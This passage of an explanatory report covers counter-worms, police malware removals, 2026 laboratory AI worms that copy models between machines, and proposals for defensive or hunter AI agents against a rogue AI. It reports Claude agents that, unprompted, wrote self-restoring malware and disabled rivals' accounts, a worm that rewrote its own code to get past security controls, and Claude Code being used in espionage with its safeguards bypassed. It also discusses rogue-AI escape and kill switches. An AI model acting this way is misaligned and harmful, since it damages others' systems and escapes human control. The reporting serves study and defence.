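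The legal powers may also not match the purpose. The PlugX warrants authorised the FBI to "seize" malware as evidence of a crime, and treated deleting it as a form of seizure. The BKA likewise justified its changes to Emotet as a way of securing evidence, and German critics argued that it had probably exceeded its powers. Germany's new law partly addresses this criticism by making the power explicit. In comments to the interior ministry, Sven Herpig, a researcher at the German think tank interface, argued that before making that change the government should clearly set out the risks, including collateral damage and proliferation.

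ImmuniWeb, a security company, warned in a comment on the Emotet clean-up that removal might damage a machine with an unusual configuration. The FBI's tests reduce that risk but cannot cover every machine, which was Bontchev's point about viruses. Unlike someone who has released a virus, an agency sending commands from one server can stop as soon as the first complaint arrives, though it cannot undo the damage already done. None of the published accounts mentions a machine broken by these operations, but most of those accounts come from the agencies that ran them.

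The same comment raises the worry that hostile states might follow this precedent and run large clean-ups of their own to disguise attacks. Outsiders would find it very hard to tell the difference. Such states already break into foreign computers, so the American and European operations probably do not lead to many more intrusions, but they may make the excuse more believable. The best safeguard so far is making the details public. The FBI released its PlugX affidavit, which lists what the command deletes, and independent researchers analyzed the Emotet uninstaller months before it ran.

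## AI worms built in the laboratory, 2026

Every worm described so far followed instructions its author had written in advance. In 2026 several research groups built or tested parts of AI worms, which use a language model to choose and carry out their steps on each machine. Much of the evidence behind recent calls for defensive AI agents comes from these experiments.

An AI worm needs a model. A model consists mostly of weights, the numbers that are set in training and determine its output. Anthropic and OpenAI keep the weights of their best models secret and run the models in data centres, so they can cut off a user who misbehaves. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, so a worm could install one on a hacked computer, and no company could switch the model off.

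### Models that install models

In 2025 Britain's AI Security Institute tested seven leading models on the separate skills that self-replication requires and found that the models did not yet have all of these skills. They were good at obtaining computers from cloud providers but struggled to install copies of themselves on those computers and to keep their access.

By May 2026, Palisade Research, an AI safety group in Berkeley, had models that could carry out every step of spreading to another machine on a test network. Each model had to find a flaw in a web application, use it to obtain login details, and start a working model with the same instructions on the hacked machine. Qwen3.6-27B, an open-weight model with 27 billion weights that ran on one GPU, copied itself in 33% of attempts. A larger Qwen model succeeded in only 6% to 19%. Anthropic's Opus 4.6 succeeded in 81% of attempts and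 OpenAI's GPT-5.4 in 33%, but both installed Qwen rather than themselves.

The 81% is therefore a poor guide to how such a worm would spread, because Qwen carries out every attack after the first machine. A worm grows only if each copy produces more than one new copy on average. At a success rate of 33%, each copy has to attack more than three machines, and at 6%, about 17. That is easy enough on a network full of vulnerable machines like the one Palisade built.

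Jamieson O'Reilly, an offensive security specialist, compared such test environments to "soft jelly". Landymore reports in *Researchers Alarmed by AI That Can Self-Replicate Into Another Machine* that O'Reilly thought even moderate monitoring could make the results look much less frightening. He also pointed out that sending 100 gigabytes to every new victim would be very noticeable. At 100 megabits a second, the transfer would take more than two hours. This objection is weaker if the model is small or if many copies of the worm can share a single model.

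### The Toronto worm

A team based mainly at the University of Toronto built a worm whose copies share models (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, 2026). The worm uses an unmodified open-weight model from 2025 that fits on a single GPU with 80 gigabytes of memory. When it enters a machine with a suitable GPU, it installs the model there. Copies on weaker machines, such as IoT devices, send their queries to the GPU machines and switch to another if one becomes unavailable.

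Small models had done badly in earlier tests of this kind. Guan and colleagues thought the main problem was a lack of specialised knowledge, not an inability to make decisions. They surrounded the model with software that divides an attack into eight phases, from looking for machines to starting a new copy. Within each phase, the software calls the model separately to propose a plan, compare it with what has already failed, take one action and summarise the result. It also looks up relevant guidance and makes the model abandon an approach that keeps failing.

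The test network had 33 virtual machines that imitated a company's servers, workstations and IoT devices. The researchers ran the worm 15 times for seven days each. Every run began with one copy that had no information about the network, and nobody helped it afterwards. On average, the worm correctly identified 31.3 vulnerabilities, gained full control of 23.1 machines and started copies of itself on 20.4. The longest chain of copies reached seven generations. The paper reports that the worm exploited 73.8% of the network, but 23.1 of 33 machines is 70%. The higher figure seems to come from dividing 23.1 by the 31.3 vulnerabilities.

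The worm identified the right weakness in 82% of attempts but gained full control in only 44%. In two-thirds of the failed exploits, it had chosen a suitable technique but written faulty code. Other copies of the worm made up for these failures by trying again. If every attempt had an independent 44% chance, at least one of three attempts would succeed 82% of the time, and at least one of five would succeed 94% of the time. The real attempts were not independent, since in an average run the worm had still not taken over about ten machines by the end of the week.

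The copies also coordinated, as Welchia's had not. Each one reserved a target before attacking it, and they shared any passwords they found.

The Toronto worm was slow, taking a week to reach about 20 machines. It spread at a roughly constant rate at first, then slowed as the easier machines ran out. Even this pace may be optimistic, because the researchers ran the model on a shared pool of GPUs to test several networks at once. In a separate test, the worm set up its own model on a hacked GPU machine in 22 of 32 attempts.

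The researchers also wrote tools to help the worm copy itself, because the model kept making mistakes when it installed the software that a new copy needed. The tools handled the routine parts, and the model dealt with whatever went wrong. With those tools, the worm started a copy on 88% of the machines it had exploited. An attacker would have to write similar tools, and Guan and colleagues left the details out of the published paper. They also gave the worm no means of hiding.

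Several times, the worm rewrote its own code after an attempt failed, sometimes to get around security controls on the machine. Because the worm could do this, Guan and colleagues had placed every containment measure outside the virtual machines, where the worm could not reach it. They also checked each machine directly instead of relying on the worm's logs. A worm that can rewrite its own code might also remove a built-in expiry date like Welchia's.

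### Why patching one flaw does not stop it

Blaster depended on one flaw, so it could not enter a machine with Microsoft's patch properly installed. The Toronto worm did not depend on any single flaw. Some of its targets had well-known software flaws, while others had default passwords, careless settings or badly written web applications. Its success rate averaged 52% across the machines in the first group and 55% across those in the second.

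If each of the 33 machines had a different weakness, fixing one weakness everywhere would protect one machine and leave the other 32 open to the worm. Many of the weaknesses also have no patch, and an administrator must change a password or a setting instead. A password stolen from one machine may also open another that has no software flaw. If defenders clean a machine without fixing every way in, a surviving copy of the worm elsewhere can reinfect it.

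The worm could also exploit flaws that became public after its model was trained. The researchers added three machines with flaws published in April and May 2026 and let the worm look up published information about them. It gained full control in 41 of 67 attempts. It did not discover these flaws itself, and for two of them it had a document with public exploit instructions. Even so, an AI worm with access to new security advisories could add exploits itself for the machines it encounters, which Hajime's author had to do by hand.

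Guan and colleagues contrast this with earlier worms, which they say people could stop by patching a fixed set of flaws. That slightly overstates how well patching worked. Blaster kept spreading long after its patch came out, and Guan and colleagues themselves note that the WannaCry worm of 2017 caused global disruption although a patch had been available for months. Older worms could also carry more than one exploit, as Welchia did. But an AI worm's list of exploits has no fixed end, so defenders cannot patch every flaw it might use.

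Ordinary maintenance still protects a machine if it removes every weakness the worm can use. The experiment could not measure how much this would help, because every target had at least one planted weakness and none had antivirus software, an active firewall or anyone monitoring it. On a real network the worm would have to find the weak machines among many sound ones, and each failed attempt would give the defenders another chance to notice it.

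### Running a model on TV boxes

An 80-gigabyte GPU is expensive and usually kept in a data centre. In *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, Zhou and Freeman (2026) examined whether a worm could run on cheap IoT devices instead. The two Anthropic researchers split a 26-billion-weight version of Google's open-weight Gemma 4 across 15 Android TV boxes. Nolan (2026) explains in *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices* that each box cost about $55 and had too little memory to hold the whole model.

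The model worked, but very slowly. According to a Chinese account, 华尔街见闻's *Claude团队又搞事*, it produced 0.39 tokens (words or parts of words) a second, so a 500-token answer would take about 21 minutes. The same account describes the researchers' calculation based on Kimwolf, a botnet that held more than two million devices at its peak, many of them TV boxes. Two million boxes in groups of 15 could run about 133,000 copies of the model. The researchers put the copies' combined output at 80,000 tokens a second, about as much as 40 of Nvidia's H100 data-centre chips, but multiplying the measured speed by the number of groups gives only about 52,000 tokens a second.

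Either figure is small for two million hacked devices, and real conditions would probably reduce it. The 15 boxes in the experiment shared a local network, while a botnet's boxes are in different homes with slower connections between them. A group also works only when all its boxes are available. If each is available 95% of the time, independently of the others, all 15 are available only 46% of the time, so the worm would need spare boxes.

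Zhou and Freeman also tested whether a model could prepare an unfamiliar device to run another model. This is fiddly even for people, because devices differ in their processors, memory and software. Qwen3.5-9B, with 9 billion weights, got a model running on 8 of the 9 types of hardware they tried. People who wrote earlier IoT worms had to prepare for each type of processor in advance. Here too, however, Qwen installed a different model, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights, rather than a copy of itself.

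The most complete test used eight cloud computers that imitated Android devices, with the worm starting on one. Among the open-weight models, only GLM-5.2, a larger model from the Chinese company Z.ai, completed every step. It reached all eight machines in four of five trials and seven in the fifth. It also spread an 8-billion-weight model in place of itself. Smaller models could do many of the steps separately but made mistakes when combining them. When each generation left notes for the next, their success rate at the setup task rose from 45% in the first generation to as much as 84% later.

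Zhou and Freeman estimate that small models will match GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at their past rate, and that small self-replicating models may become possible soon after. Gregory Kurtzer, the founder of Rocky Linux, wrote that the experiment "was engineered to succeed". He noted that the researchers' own software launched the AI programs, that the programs had explicit instructions to spread, and that the target machines required no login. Deccan Chronicle's *AI Models May Soon Self-Replicate Without Access To Data Centers, Anthropic Warns* (2026) also reports that the tests left out some security steps.

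Kurtzer's criticism fairly describes the experiment, which tested installation much more than breaking in. The Toronto worm did break into machines, but its model needed a large GPU. Neither team showed a model on cheap devices breaking into other cheap devices and copying itself there. The two results make such a worm more plausible, but somebody would still have to combine them.

Zhou and Freeman expect a worm of this kind to double in size every few days and to be hard to shut down because, like Hajime, it would have no central point to switch off. At that rate, defenders would have more time than they had against Code Red. If the worm doubled every three days, one infected device would become about 16,000 in six weeks and two million in about nine. Defenders could use that time only if they noticed the infection and could get into the devices to remove it.

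These experiments do not show that an AI worm is loose on the internet. In May 2026 O'Reilly said that, as far as he knew, nobody had released malware that copied itself using a model on the hacked machines. Red Code's *Anthropic warns self-replicating AI could spread to your smart devices* (2026) noted in October that Anthropic's research did not demonstrate an autonomous AI worm in the wild. Experts quoted in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* worried more about criminals using AI agents to automate familiar attacks. Such automation is already happening, and Guan and colleagues cite an espionage campaign in which Anthropic's Claude Code, with its safeguards bypassed, carried out 80% to 90% of the operations.

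### Agents that attacked each other

The researchers in all these replication tests told the models to spread. In another experiment, models wrote self-replicating malware while trying to finish an ordinary programming job. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems*, published on 13 August 2026, includes this experiment in a series testing how AI agents behave when they meet as equals with their own goals. According to SecurityWeek's *Conflicting Test Goals Pushed Claude Agents to Deploy Self-Replicating Malware*, Anthropic designed the experiment to mirror behaviour it had already seen in real use.

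Three copies of the same Claude model each had a virtual machine and four hours to translate a Python program on a fourth machine, one into Rust, one into Go and one into TypeScript. Only one version could end up in use, and none of the agents knew at first that the others existed. When an agent found that its work had disappeared, it assumed somebody was deliberately obstructing it.

凤凰网's *三个Claude互相封号、投毒、栽赃！* (2026), a Chinese report on the research, describes how the agents then used scripts that repeatedly searched for a rival's program and stopped it. When rivals stopped those scripts, the agents wrote malware that restored itself after deletion and changed its name to avoid detection. Some agents also disabled the others' accounts. One model, Mythos Preview, wrote in its reasoning that this was aggressive and might harm real colleagues, but that otherwise the three would overwrite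 each other's work forever.

TechRadar's *Why are paranoid Claude agents launching a turf war* notes that the agents sometimes recognised the conflict and asked for a human to step in. Anthropic ran the test 120 times with each model, and one of the newer ones, Mythos 5, reached a truce in 98% of its runs. The agents removed their malware and apologised in messages attached to their code. But ThaiCERT's *Researchers Find AI Agents Creating Malware to Attack Each Other* (2026) reports that they still tried to disable each other first. On a real system, they might do damage before reaching a truce.

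The malware may not have been a worm in the strict sense. The published accounts describe programs that kept restoring themselves during a fight over a shared server, not programs that broke into machines outside the test. The agents had administrator rights from the start, so they did not need an exploit to lock each other out. Each agent mistook another's legitimate work for sabotage, even though all three were copies of one model with the same safety training.

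## Proposals for defensive AI agents that spread

The agents in Anthropic's experiment attacked one another without anyone asking them to. Several proposals call for deliberately sending software to attack other software, and the most detailed predates today's language models. In August 2017 the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the US military, asked for autonomous programs that would enter other people's networks and disable botnets there.

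### DARPA's plan for botnets

Most machines in a botnet belong to people who have nothing to do with its attacks, so the military cannot solve the botnet problem by securing its own computers. DARPA's call for proposals, *Harnessing Autonomy for Countering Cyber-adversary Systems (HACCS)* (2017), refers to these neutral networks as "gray space". The programme manager, Keromytis (2017), added in his presentation to potential bidders, *Harnessing Autonomy for Countering Cyberadversary Systems (HACCS)*, that most botnet machines were outside American jurisdiction. He listed Welchia, Hajime and Santy (a 2004 worm that attacked web forums) as examples of an approach that was feasible in principle but unreliable and unsafe, and HACCS was an attempt to fix those two faults.

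The plan had six steps:

1. Find the botnet. Software analyses internet traffic to identify infected networks, the devices on them and the versions of software those devices run.
2. Prepare exploits. A second system turns public descriptions of known flaws into exploits that do not disrupt the device.
3. Insert an agent. It may enter through a clean device near the infected one, such as a router, if that is easier.
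4. Move towards the infected device. The agent finds its way through a network it may know little about, using more known flaws or reused passwords.
5. Neutralise the malware. The agent either enters the infected device or blocks its traffic from a neighbouring one.
6. Stop. The agent shuts down when it has finished, or when it finds that the network has no botnet.

DARPA wanted exploits only for flaws that were already public. That was a mild restriction, judging by a Verizon report Keromytis cited, in which 99.9% of exploited flaws had been public for more than a year.

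The agents would not necessarily have been worms. The call specifies "lateral movement", which means moving between machines inside a network, and does not mention copying. The operators would also choose the networks, so an agent that obeyed its limits, unlike Welchia, would not move from one victim's network to the next. But it might break into several clean devices within a network on its way to the infected one.

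### Permission and limits in HACCS

The agents had to work even if owners did not know about the infection and took no part in removing it. Defense One's *DARPA looks for tech to wipe out botnets, cyberattacks* (2017) drew attention to this lack of permission. DARPA intended to pass the technology to agencies with the legal authority to use it. Asked whether defenders would therefore need authority for offensive operations, Keromytis replied that doctrine, authority and law were outside the programme's technical scope. A research agency can reasonably leave the law to others, but this meant HACCS could meet all its targets without establishing that anyone could lawfully use the result.

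DARPA put more effort into limiting the agents' behaviour. Each agent would follow "rules of operation" that defined which networks and devices it had to avoid, how far it could move and when it had to stop. It could stay on a device to keep new malware out, but only for a limited time. The rules would also determine whether and how an agent could act in power grids and factories, which were not automatically off limits.

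The agency wanted developers to verify that an agent's code was correct and that it followed these rules. It set targets for three phases of 16 months each:

| Target | Phase 1 | Phase 2 | Phase 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of internet addresses characterised | 5% | 25% | 80% |
| Accuracy in detecting botnets and identifying devices | 80% | 90% | 95% |
| Exploits for known flaws | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
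| Simulated network layouts the agents can handle | 10 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Share of the agents' code verified | 30% | 75% | 95% |

A detector that is 95% accurate could still send agents into many clean networks. Suppose that 1% of networks contain a botnet and that the detector is wrong 5% of the time, whether or not a network is infected. Out of 10,000 networks, it would flag 95 of the 100 infected ones and 495 of the 9,900 clean ones, so about five in six flagged networks would be clean. An agent that found no botnet would shut down, but only after breaking in. A second, independent check before entry would prevent many of these mistakes.

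Verification also has limits. It can show that an agent obeys its rules, but people still have to write the right rules, and it cannot guarantee how an unfamiliar camera will react to an exploit. DARPA recognised the second problem and asked for exploits that would stay safe even when the software had misidentified a device. This is difficult because an exploit usually depends on the exact version of the program running on the device.

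### What became of HACCS

In 2018 DARPA hired several companies, including Kudu Dynamics, which received $7.9 million, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Kudu Dynamics joins DARPA trusted computing project to devise cyber security for*. DARPA's budget document, *Exhibit R-2A, RDT&E Project Justification* (2019), lists funding of $15.2 million for 2018, $19 million for 2019 and $22.5 million for 2020, or about $57 million in all.

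The same document describes plans to test the agents in synthetic environments in 2019 and evaluate them in "contained environments" in 2020. DARPA also planned to discuss with other agencies how the technology might fit into their existing systems. In the summer of 2020, Janes (2020) reported that DARPA's Peter Highnam considered HACCS one of the agency's flagship efforts and said it was making progress.

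DARPA has since marked the programme as complete on its web page, *Harnessing Autonomy for Countering Cyberadversary Systems*, but gives no results there. There appears to be no public record of how many of the targets the companies met, or of a HACCS agent entering a real botnet victim's network. The agents may have worked well in secret, but outsiders cannot learn from HACCS how often such agents would crash a device or enter the wrong network, which they would most need to know before supporting a larger version.

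### Agents for a military's own networks

NATO began a related project in 2016 for networks run by its own forces. Its research group assumed that in a war with a technically sophisticated enemy, malware would get into NATO's battlefield networks and weapon systems. The group therefore designed intelligent agents that could move around those networks and fight the malware, and planned how to develop them. In later designs based on this work, an expert on the system an agent protects writes rules of engagement that limit what the agent may do there.

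Armed forces that release the agents on their own machines largely avoid the problem of consent, since they also suffer the consequences of mistakes. The agents don't need to break in either, because the owner can install software on every machine in advance to receive them, as the operators of the ARPANET computers did for Creeper. The owner can also ban copying altogether or allow it only onto listed machines.

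Stopping an agent may still be difficult on a battlefield, where the enemy may jam the link a commander would use to call it off. The agent then has to rely on its rules without further instructions, which makes mistakes in those rules more serious.

Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory has funded similar research. *Autonomous Resilient Cyber Defence* (2025), a newsletter from Frazer-Nash, one of the lead contractors, describes the goal as "Full Auto" defence for military platforms that can protect and repair themselves. As the programme entered its final year, Frazer-Nash said that several of its concepts were ready to support human defenders, which is useful but well short of full automation.

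### Digital vermin

*Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), from the think tank RAND, considers a much worse emergency, in which a rogue AI has spread around the world, or soon will, and threatens human well-being and the survival of the US government. Vermeer looks only at technical measures that the United States might take alone, at short notice and with worldwide effect. This excludes local measures such as cutting the power to a data centre, although he thinks these would probably be an important part of any response.

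Two of Vermeer's options are programs that spread. He classes both as "tool AI", meaning narrow systems with little or no freedom to act on their own. The first is digital vermin, which would copy themselves onto as many machines as possible and use up the computing power that the rogue AI needs. They would act like malware that mines cryptocurrency on hacked machines, except that their calculations would be useless. Vermeer credits the idea to his colleague Edward Geist, who had imagined digital organisms escaping from simulations into real computers.

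Suppose a processor divides its time equally between the rogue AI and one of the owner's programs. If the vermin start 18 programs on the same machine, the time is split 20 ways, and the rogue AI's share falls from 50% to 5%. The owner's program also falls to 5%, which could be dangerous if that program manages a hospital's records. The rogue AI can also start more programs, or shut down the vermin if it controls the machine.

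Vermeer lists three requirements:

- The vermin must be able to break into new systems, stay there and run.
- They must be able to change themselves enough to live on unfamiliar systems and compete with the rogue AI.
- Ideally, they should have a kill switch so that people can remove them after the crisis.

Vermeer considers the first requirement practical because the rogue AI would presumably already have these abilities. This is a reasonable guess about what would be technically possible by then, but the defenders might not have a program as good as the rogue AI's. He notes that the approach also depends on the rogue AI not having secured the machines it controls against the vermin.

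Vermeer is less sure about the second requirement, since a capable enough rogue AI might remove the vermin faster than they could adapt. The requirement also fits poorly with his definition of tool AI, because a program that rewrites itself to survive in new places has considerable freedom to act on its own.

### The trouble with a kill switch

Vermeer treats the kill switch as optional because cleaning up afterwards might be a secondary concern in an emergency this severe, and because the rogue AI might find the switch and use it against the vermin.

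A signed stop command, like the one Bontchev suggested, would be harder to misuse. But the rogue AI might steal the key, or study captured copies until it found a mistake in the code that checks signatures. The operators could instead have every copy stop unless it regularly received a signed message to continue. People could then end the operation by doing nothing, but the rogue AI could end it by blocking the messages. Making the vermin harder for the rogue AI to stop therefore tends to make them harder for people to stop too.

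AI companies are already building kill switches for their own systems, according to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026), but researchers don't yet know whether people can stop a capable AI designed to evade them. Vermin that had evolved to survive a rogue AI's attacks might be such a system.

### Hunter/killer AI

Vermeer's other program, hunter/killer AI, would look for the rogue AI on the machines it had infected and remove it. This makes it the closer relative of Welchia. It needs the same ability to break into systems and stay there, and two other things:

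- It must be able to disrupt, contain or remove an opponent that adapts and has a lot of computing power.
- It must remain under human control, or at least reliably share human aims.

Vermeer suspects that no program built to hunt a rogue AI can both defeat it and stay under control. The rogue AI can act immediately and try anything, so a hunter that has to wait for approval or avoid certain actions may lose to it. A hunter with the same independence might escape control too. Other AI systems could supervise the hunter, but Vermeer thinks their restrictions might also make it too weak to compete.

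He thinks the hunter might make up for its restrictions by having more computing power, if that makes an AI more capable. Governments could give it whole data centres, whereas the rogue AI would have to gather computing power from scattered machines while their owners tried to keep it out.

The experiment with Android TV boxes partly supports him, since even millions of hacked boxes would provide only a tiny share of the computing power that a government or a large company could supply. But a rogue AI might also have taken over data centres, or rented space in them with stolen money. Extra computing power also cannot get the hunter into a machine if the rogue AI has closed every way in.

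The advantage also depends on where the hunter's model runs. A hunter that runs entirely on the machines it enters has only their computing power, like the rogue AI. To use the data centres, a hunter's copies must stay connected to them. That would help the operators control the copies, because switching off the model in the data centre would stop them from planning anything new. But the rogue AI could attack the connection.

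In January 2026 Vox's *How to kill a rogue AI* compared fighting one AI with another to the release of cane toads in Australia in the 1930s. The toads did little to control the beetles they were supposed to eat, but killed many other animals and still cause damage. The comparison suits digital vermin better than hunter/killer AI, since the vermin are meant to be a pest, but a hunter that got out of control could cause similar damage.

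Nate Soares, who co-wrote the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, told Vox that he broadly agreed with Vermeer's conclusions but was even more sceptical about using AI to keep AI in check. Vox does not report his reasons, but an obvious one is that if developers knew how to make a very capable AI that reliably did what people wanted, they would have been less likely to lose control of the first one. A hunter built in a hurry during the crisis would also have had less testing than the AI that caused it.

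### Better than nuclear weapons or shutting down the internet

Vermeer compares the two programs with two other measures. One is to explode nuclear weapons in space so that their electromagnetic pulses damage electronics on the ground. He estimates that covering the mainland United States with a strong enough pulse would take 50 to 100 explosions. Ordinary buildings might shield much of the equipment inside them, and other nuclear powers might mistake the explosions for an attack.

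The other is to shut down the internet. One way would be to switch off the root servers of the internet's directory of names, which are run by 12 organisations, nine of them headquartered in the United States. But a rogue AI could store the addresses it needed and do without the directory. Cutting the physical connections would be harder, because networks meet at more than 1,500 exchange points. Even a successful shutdown would only contain the rogue AI, and people would have to remove it without using the internet.

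Vermeer judges tool AI "relatively more likely to be effective" than these alternatives, though highly speculative. It does less damage to infrastructure than either of them, and a hunter could actually remove the rogue AI. But he is comparing it with two very bad options. He concludes overall that none of the existing tools is likely to be reliable, so governments should concentrate on prevention and make plans with other countries before a crisis.

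He also suggests combining the measures, for example by releasing tool AI and then shutting down the internet to stop the rogue AI from spreading and coordinating. He does not mention that the shutdown would also cut the hunters off from their data centres and from anyone trying to stop them. After the shutdown, copies that could keep working alone would be the most useful but also the hardest to recall.

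It is unclear who would authorise the release. Vermeer assumes that the US government could act alone, and he discusses how other countries might respond to nuclear explosions but not to American software breaking into their computers. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of a RAND exercise about a worldwide cyberattack by rogue AI agents. Participants acted as the National Security Council's most senior committee and recommended a response to the president. A real decision to release a hunter would probably go to the same committee. Any government that noticed the hunter in its own networks would have to work out very quickly whether it was under attack.

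### Clark's white blood cells

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, raised the idea of defensive agents in issue 467 of his newsletter, *Import AI*, in August 2026, after describing the Toronto worm. He expects the internet to become a complicated ecology of attacking and defending agents, some of which may survive on stolen computing power beyond human control. He writes that people may therefore need to release their own agents as "kinds of white blood cells".

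Clark makes the suggestion in a single sentence and does not say who would release the agents, which machines they could enter or how anyone would stop them. It is better to read it as a prediction about what people may be forced to do than as a plan. Vermeer would release a hunter in an extreme emergency and hope to remove it afterwards, whereas Clark's agents would always be present, like white blood cells. Permanent agents could respond to an infection while it was still small, but they would need a permanent legal basis, regular updates and somebody to take responsibility for them over many years.

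White blood cells protect the body they belong to, but defensive agents would spread across an internet of millions of networks whose owners disagree about which software is harmful. A security company's scanner can look the same from outside as a criminal's. Even white blood cells sometimes attack healthy tissue, and defensive agents from two governments might attack each other.

### Turning the Toronto worm into a repair tool

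Guan and colleagues, who built the Toronto worm, have a more limited idea. They list adapting the worm to find and patch flaws as a possible defence, but do not describe testing such a version. Their more detailed discussion of defences is about organisations using AI to find weaknesses in "their own infrastructure", and they do not propose releasing the worm on the internet.

Ordinary patching software installs updates from vendors. An AI repair tool might also find weaknesses that have no patch, such as default passwords, and suggest a repair for each.

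But the worm wrote faulty code too often to make those repairs safely without supervision. A failed exploit on a test machine does little harm, but a failed repair could take a company's server offline. Guan and colleagues therefore want tools that automatically check whether a flaw is real and whether a patch works, along with better forecasts of how long patching will take.

Defenders might have time for these checks. The Toronto worm took about five days to reach half of its test network because it had to query its model hundreds of times for each target. Guan and colleagues expect this time to shrink as models improve.

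An organisation also has little reason to let a repair tool copy itself. It can run the tool from one computer, give it the passwords it needs, and have a person approve each change. The tool then doesn't need to break in, and the organisation can stop it by shutting down one program. Copies might help to find forgotten computers, as with Dave Aitel's nematodes, but an AI agent could also look for those from a central position, at least on the parts of the network it could reach.

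Guan and colleagues also recommend dividing networks into small segments and checking every request for access, even from inside. These defences would stop a spreading repair tool as well. Their test network had neither protection, and every machine could reach every other. On a network with both, a defensive worm would have to break through the same barriers as a malicious one, or the owner would have to make exceptions for it that an attacker might use.

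Owners who test their own networks can choose a quiet weekend, keep backups, warn their staff and disconnect the network if something goes wrong, but nobody could do all that for the millions of strangers' machines involved in a release on the open internet. For laboratory experiments with autonomous agents, Guan and colleagues recommend isolated networks, monitoring, a kill switch and an independent review of the containment plan. Agents released on the open internet could still have monitoring and a kill switch, but no isolated network would contain them if those failed.

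## What the worm cases imply for defensive AI agents

The table compares Welchia, Wifatch and Hajime with the clean-ups that police carried out under court orders.

| | Welchia (2003) | Wifatch (public from 2015) | Hajime (from 2016) | Court-ordered removal (2021–2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entry | Exploits for two Windows flaws | Weak or default passwords | Factory passwords, later exploits too | Mostly the intruders' own servers and web shells |
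| Consent | None | None, but it left owners a message | None | A court's approval; owners usually heard afterwards |
| Repair | Deleted Blaster and patched some machines | Removed known malware and stopped Telnet until the next restart | Blocked four ports, at first only until the next restart | Removed the malware, but usually left owners to fix the flaw |
| Stopping rule | Deleted itself once the machine's clock reached 2004 | None known, though a restart removed it | None known | Time limits on American warrants; no spreading copies to stop |
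| Measured harm | Web services on 50,000 Navy PCs nearly stopped | None published | About 120 million failed break-in attempts in a sample of one root server's traffic | None published, but most accounts come from the agencies |
| Measured benefit | No count of patched machines | Held tens of thousands of devices; no count of infections prevented | Held about 40,000 devices at a time; effect on Mirai unknown | Cut off more than 50,000 systems from Emotet; cleared PlugX from about 4,258 US computers and networks |

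Nobody measured how many infections the three worms prevented. The antivirus firm Sophos noted that Mirai had declined as Hajime grew, but said only that "one might infer" a connection. The police have better figures because they sent each command from machines they controlled and could log it. They still didn't count how many crimes they prevented, only how many machines they cleaned.

Welchia disrupted large networks within days, but Wifatch and Hajime occupied neglected devices for years with little reported damage. Since counter-worms don't always cause disasters, it is fair to ask which of the old objections would still apply to a better program.

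### Load on networks

Most of Welchia's damage came from its pings. In *Urgent*, Pearson (2003) passed on reports on 19 August 2003 of serious slowdowns at several universities. Rowe (2003) replied from Oakland University that the pings had "effectively stopped all traffic" there, though the university was also dealing with a power cut. The repairs added traffic too, and Time's *Attack Of The World Wide Worms* reported that some networks went down because too many PCs were downloading Microsoft's fix at once.

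Better engineering would prevent most of this. If 300 copies divided a block of 65,536 addresses and each sent one ping a second, they would cover the block in under four minutes with 65,536 pings. Three hundred copies of Welchia, which did not divide the work, would have sent 19.7 million. The Toronto worm's copies did coordinate, but a counter-worm can coordinate its copies without a language model.

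Sending a 100-gigabyte model to one machine also takes as much data as 55 of those 19.7-million-ping sweeps. Guan and colleagues point out that an attacker can run the model on stolen GPUs without paying for them. A defender who did the same would be taking computing power from the people the defender was meant to protect.

The defender could instead run the model in its own data centre. The Toronto worm made hundreds of queries per target. If each device took 500 queries at one cent each, covering two million devices would cost $10 million, which a government could easily afford. AI therefore weakens the objection about load if the defender supplies the computing power.

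### Repairs on untested machines

Even skilled staff sometimes break their own systems while updating them. Between 11 and 17 November 2026, outages hit several large American organisations. Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes*, report that Microsoft traced its outage partly to a hidden defect in a network fix it had begun installing over the summer. Apple blamed an internal update. On 17 November the National Security Agency (NSA) lost an internal network used for classified information. Jay Clayton, the US director of national intelligence, said that patching after October's PHP alert had caused some systems, including some at the NSA, to "not come back up".

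The evidence for Clayton's explanation is thin. The NSA said only that the network went offline during scheduled routine maintenance, which may or may not have included those patches. The government found no sign of a link between the outages, and JPMorgan Chase blamed its own on a software bug. But *Trump Spy Chief Gives Chilling Warning About More Outages* (Francis, 2026) reports that Clayton expected more "glitches, gaps, interruptions in service". *Recent tech outages raise concerns over how agencies, businesses maintain critical systems* (DiMolfetta, 2026) also cites former security officials who warn that pressure to fix flaws quickly can increase downtime.

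If Clayton is right, the NSA could not patch its own systems without an outage, even though its staff knew the machines and could work on them directly. An agent repairing a stranger's machine would have neither advantage.

Waiting can also do harm. The Navy was still testing Microsoft's patch when Welchia arrived, and Captain Chris Christopher told Route Fifty that it "would have been nice" to install it two days earlier. An AI agent could also avoid several of Welchia's mistakes by checking the language, service pack and proxy settings before downloading a patch, saving the old configuration, and undoing the change if something went wrong.

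Justin Cappos, a security professor at New York University, told Grantham-Philips and colleagues that AI was not quite as good at fixing bugs as at exploiting them. The Toronto worm often wrote faulty code, but it used a small model. Guan and colleagues expect such errors to become rarer as models improve. AI therefore weakens this objection, perhaps by a lot.

Self-propagation still leaves less time to notice a mistake. Suppose a repair breaks one device in 1,000. An operator who repairs 1,000 devices and then waits has a 63% chance of breaking at least one, and can look for the fault before repairing more. If a worm's copies double every hour and the first complaint arrives six hours after the fault appears, the number of copies will have grown 64-fold by then.

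### Loss of control

A worm can escape the limits its creators try to set. *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* (Halstead and Righetti, 2026) gives the example of NotPetya, a 2017 worm that damaged data. Its creators designed it to confine the damage to Ukraine, but it caused severe harm around the world, at a cost of about $10 billion.

Ordinary programs can nevertheless follow simple rules fairly well. Welchia mostly stopped on time, and Hajime's updates reached nearly every copy soon after midnight. Herwig and colleagues found that Hajime did not scan addresses belonging to the US Department of Defense, the US Postal Service, General Electric or Hewlett Packard. Researchers could learn this by studying the program because its copies did not generate their own rules.

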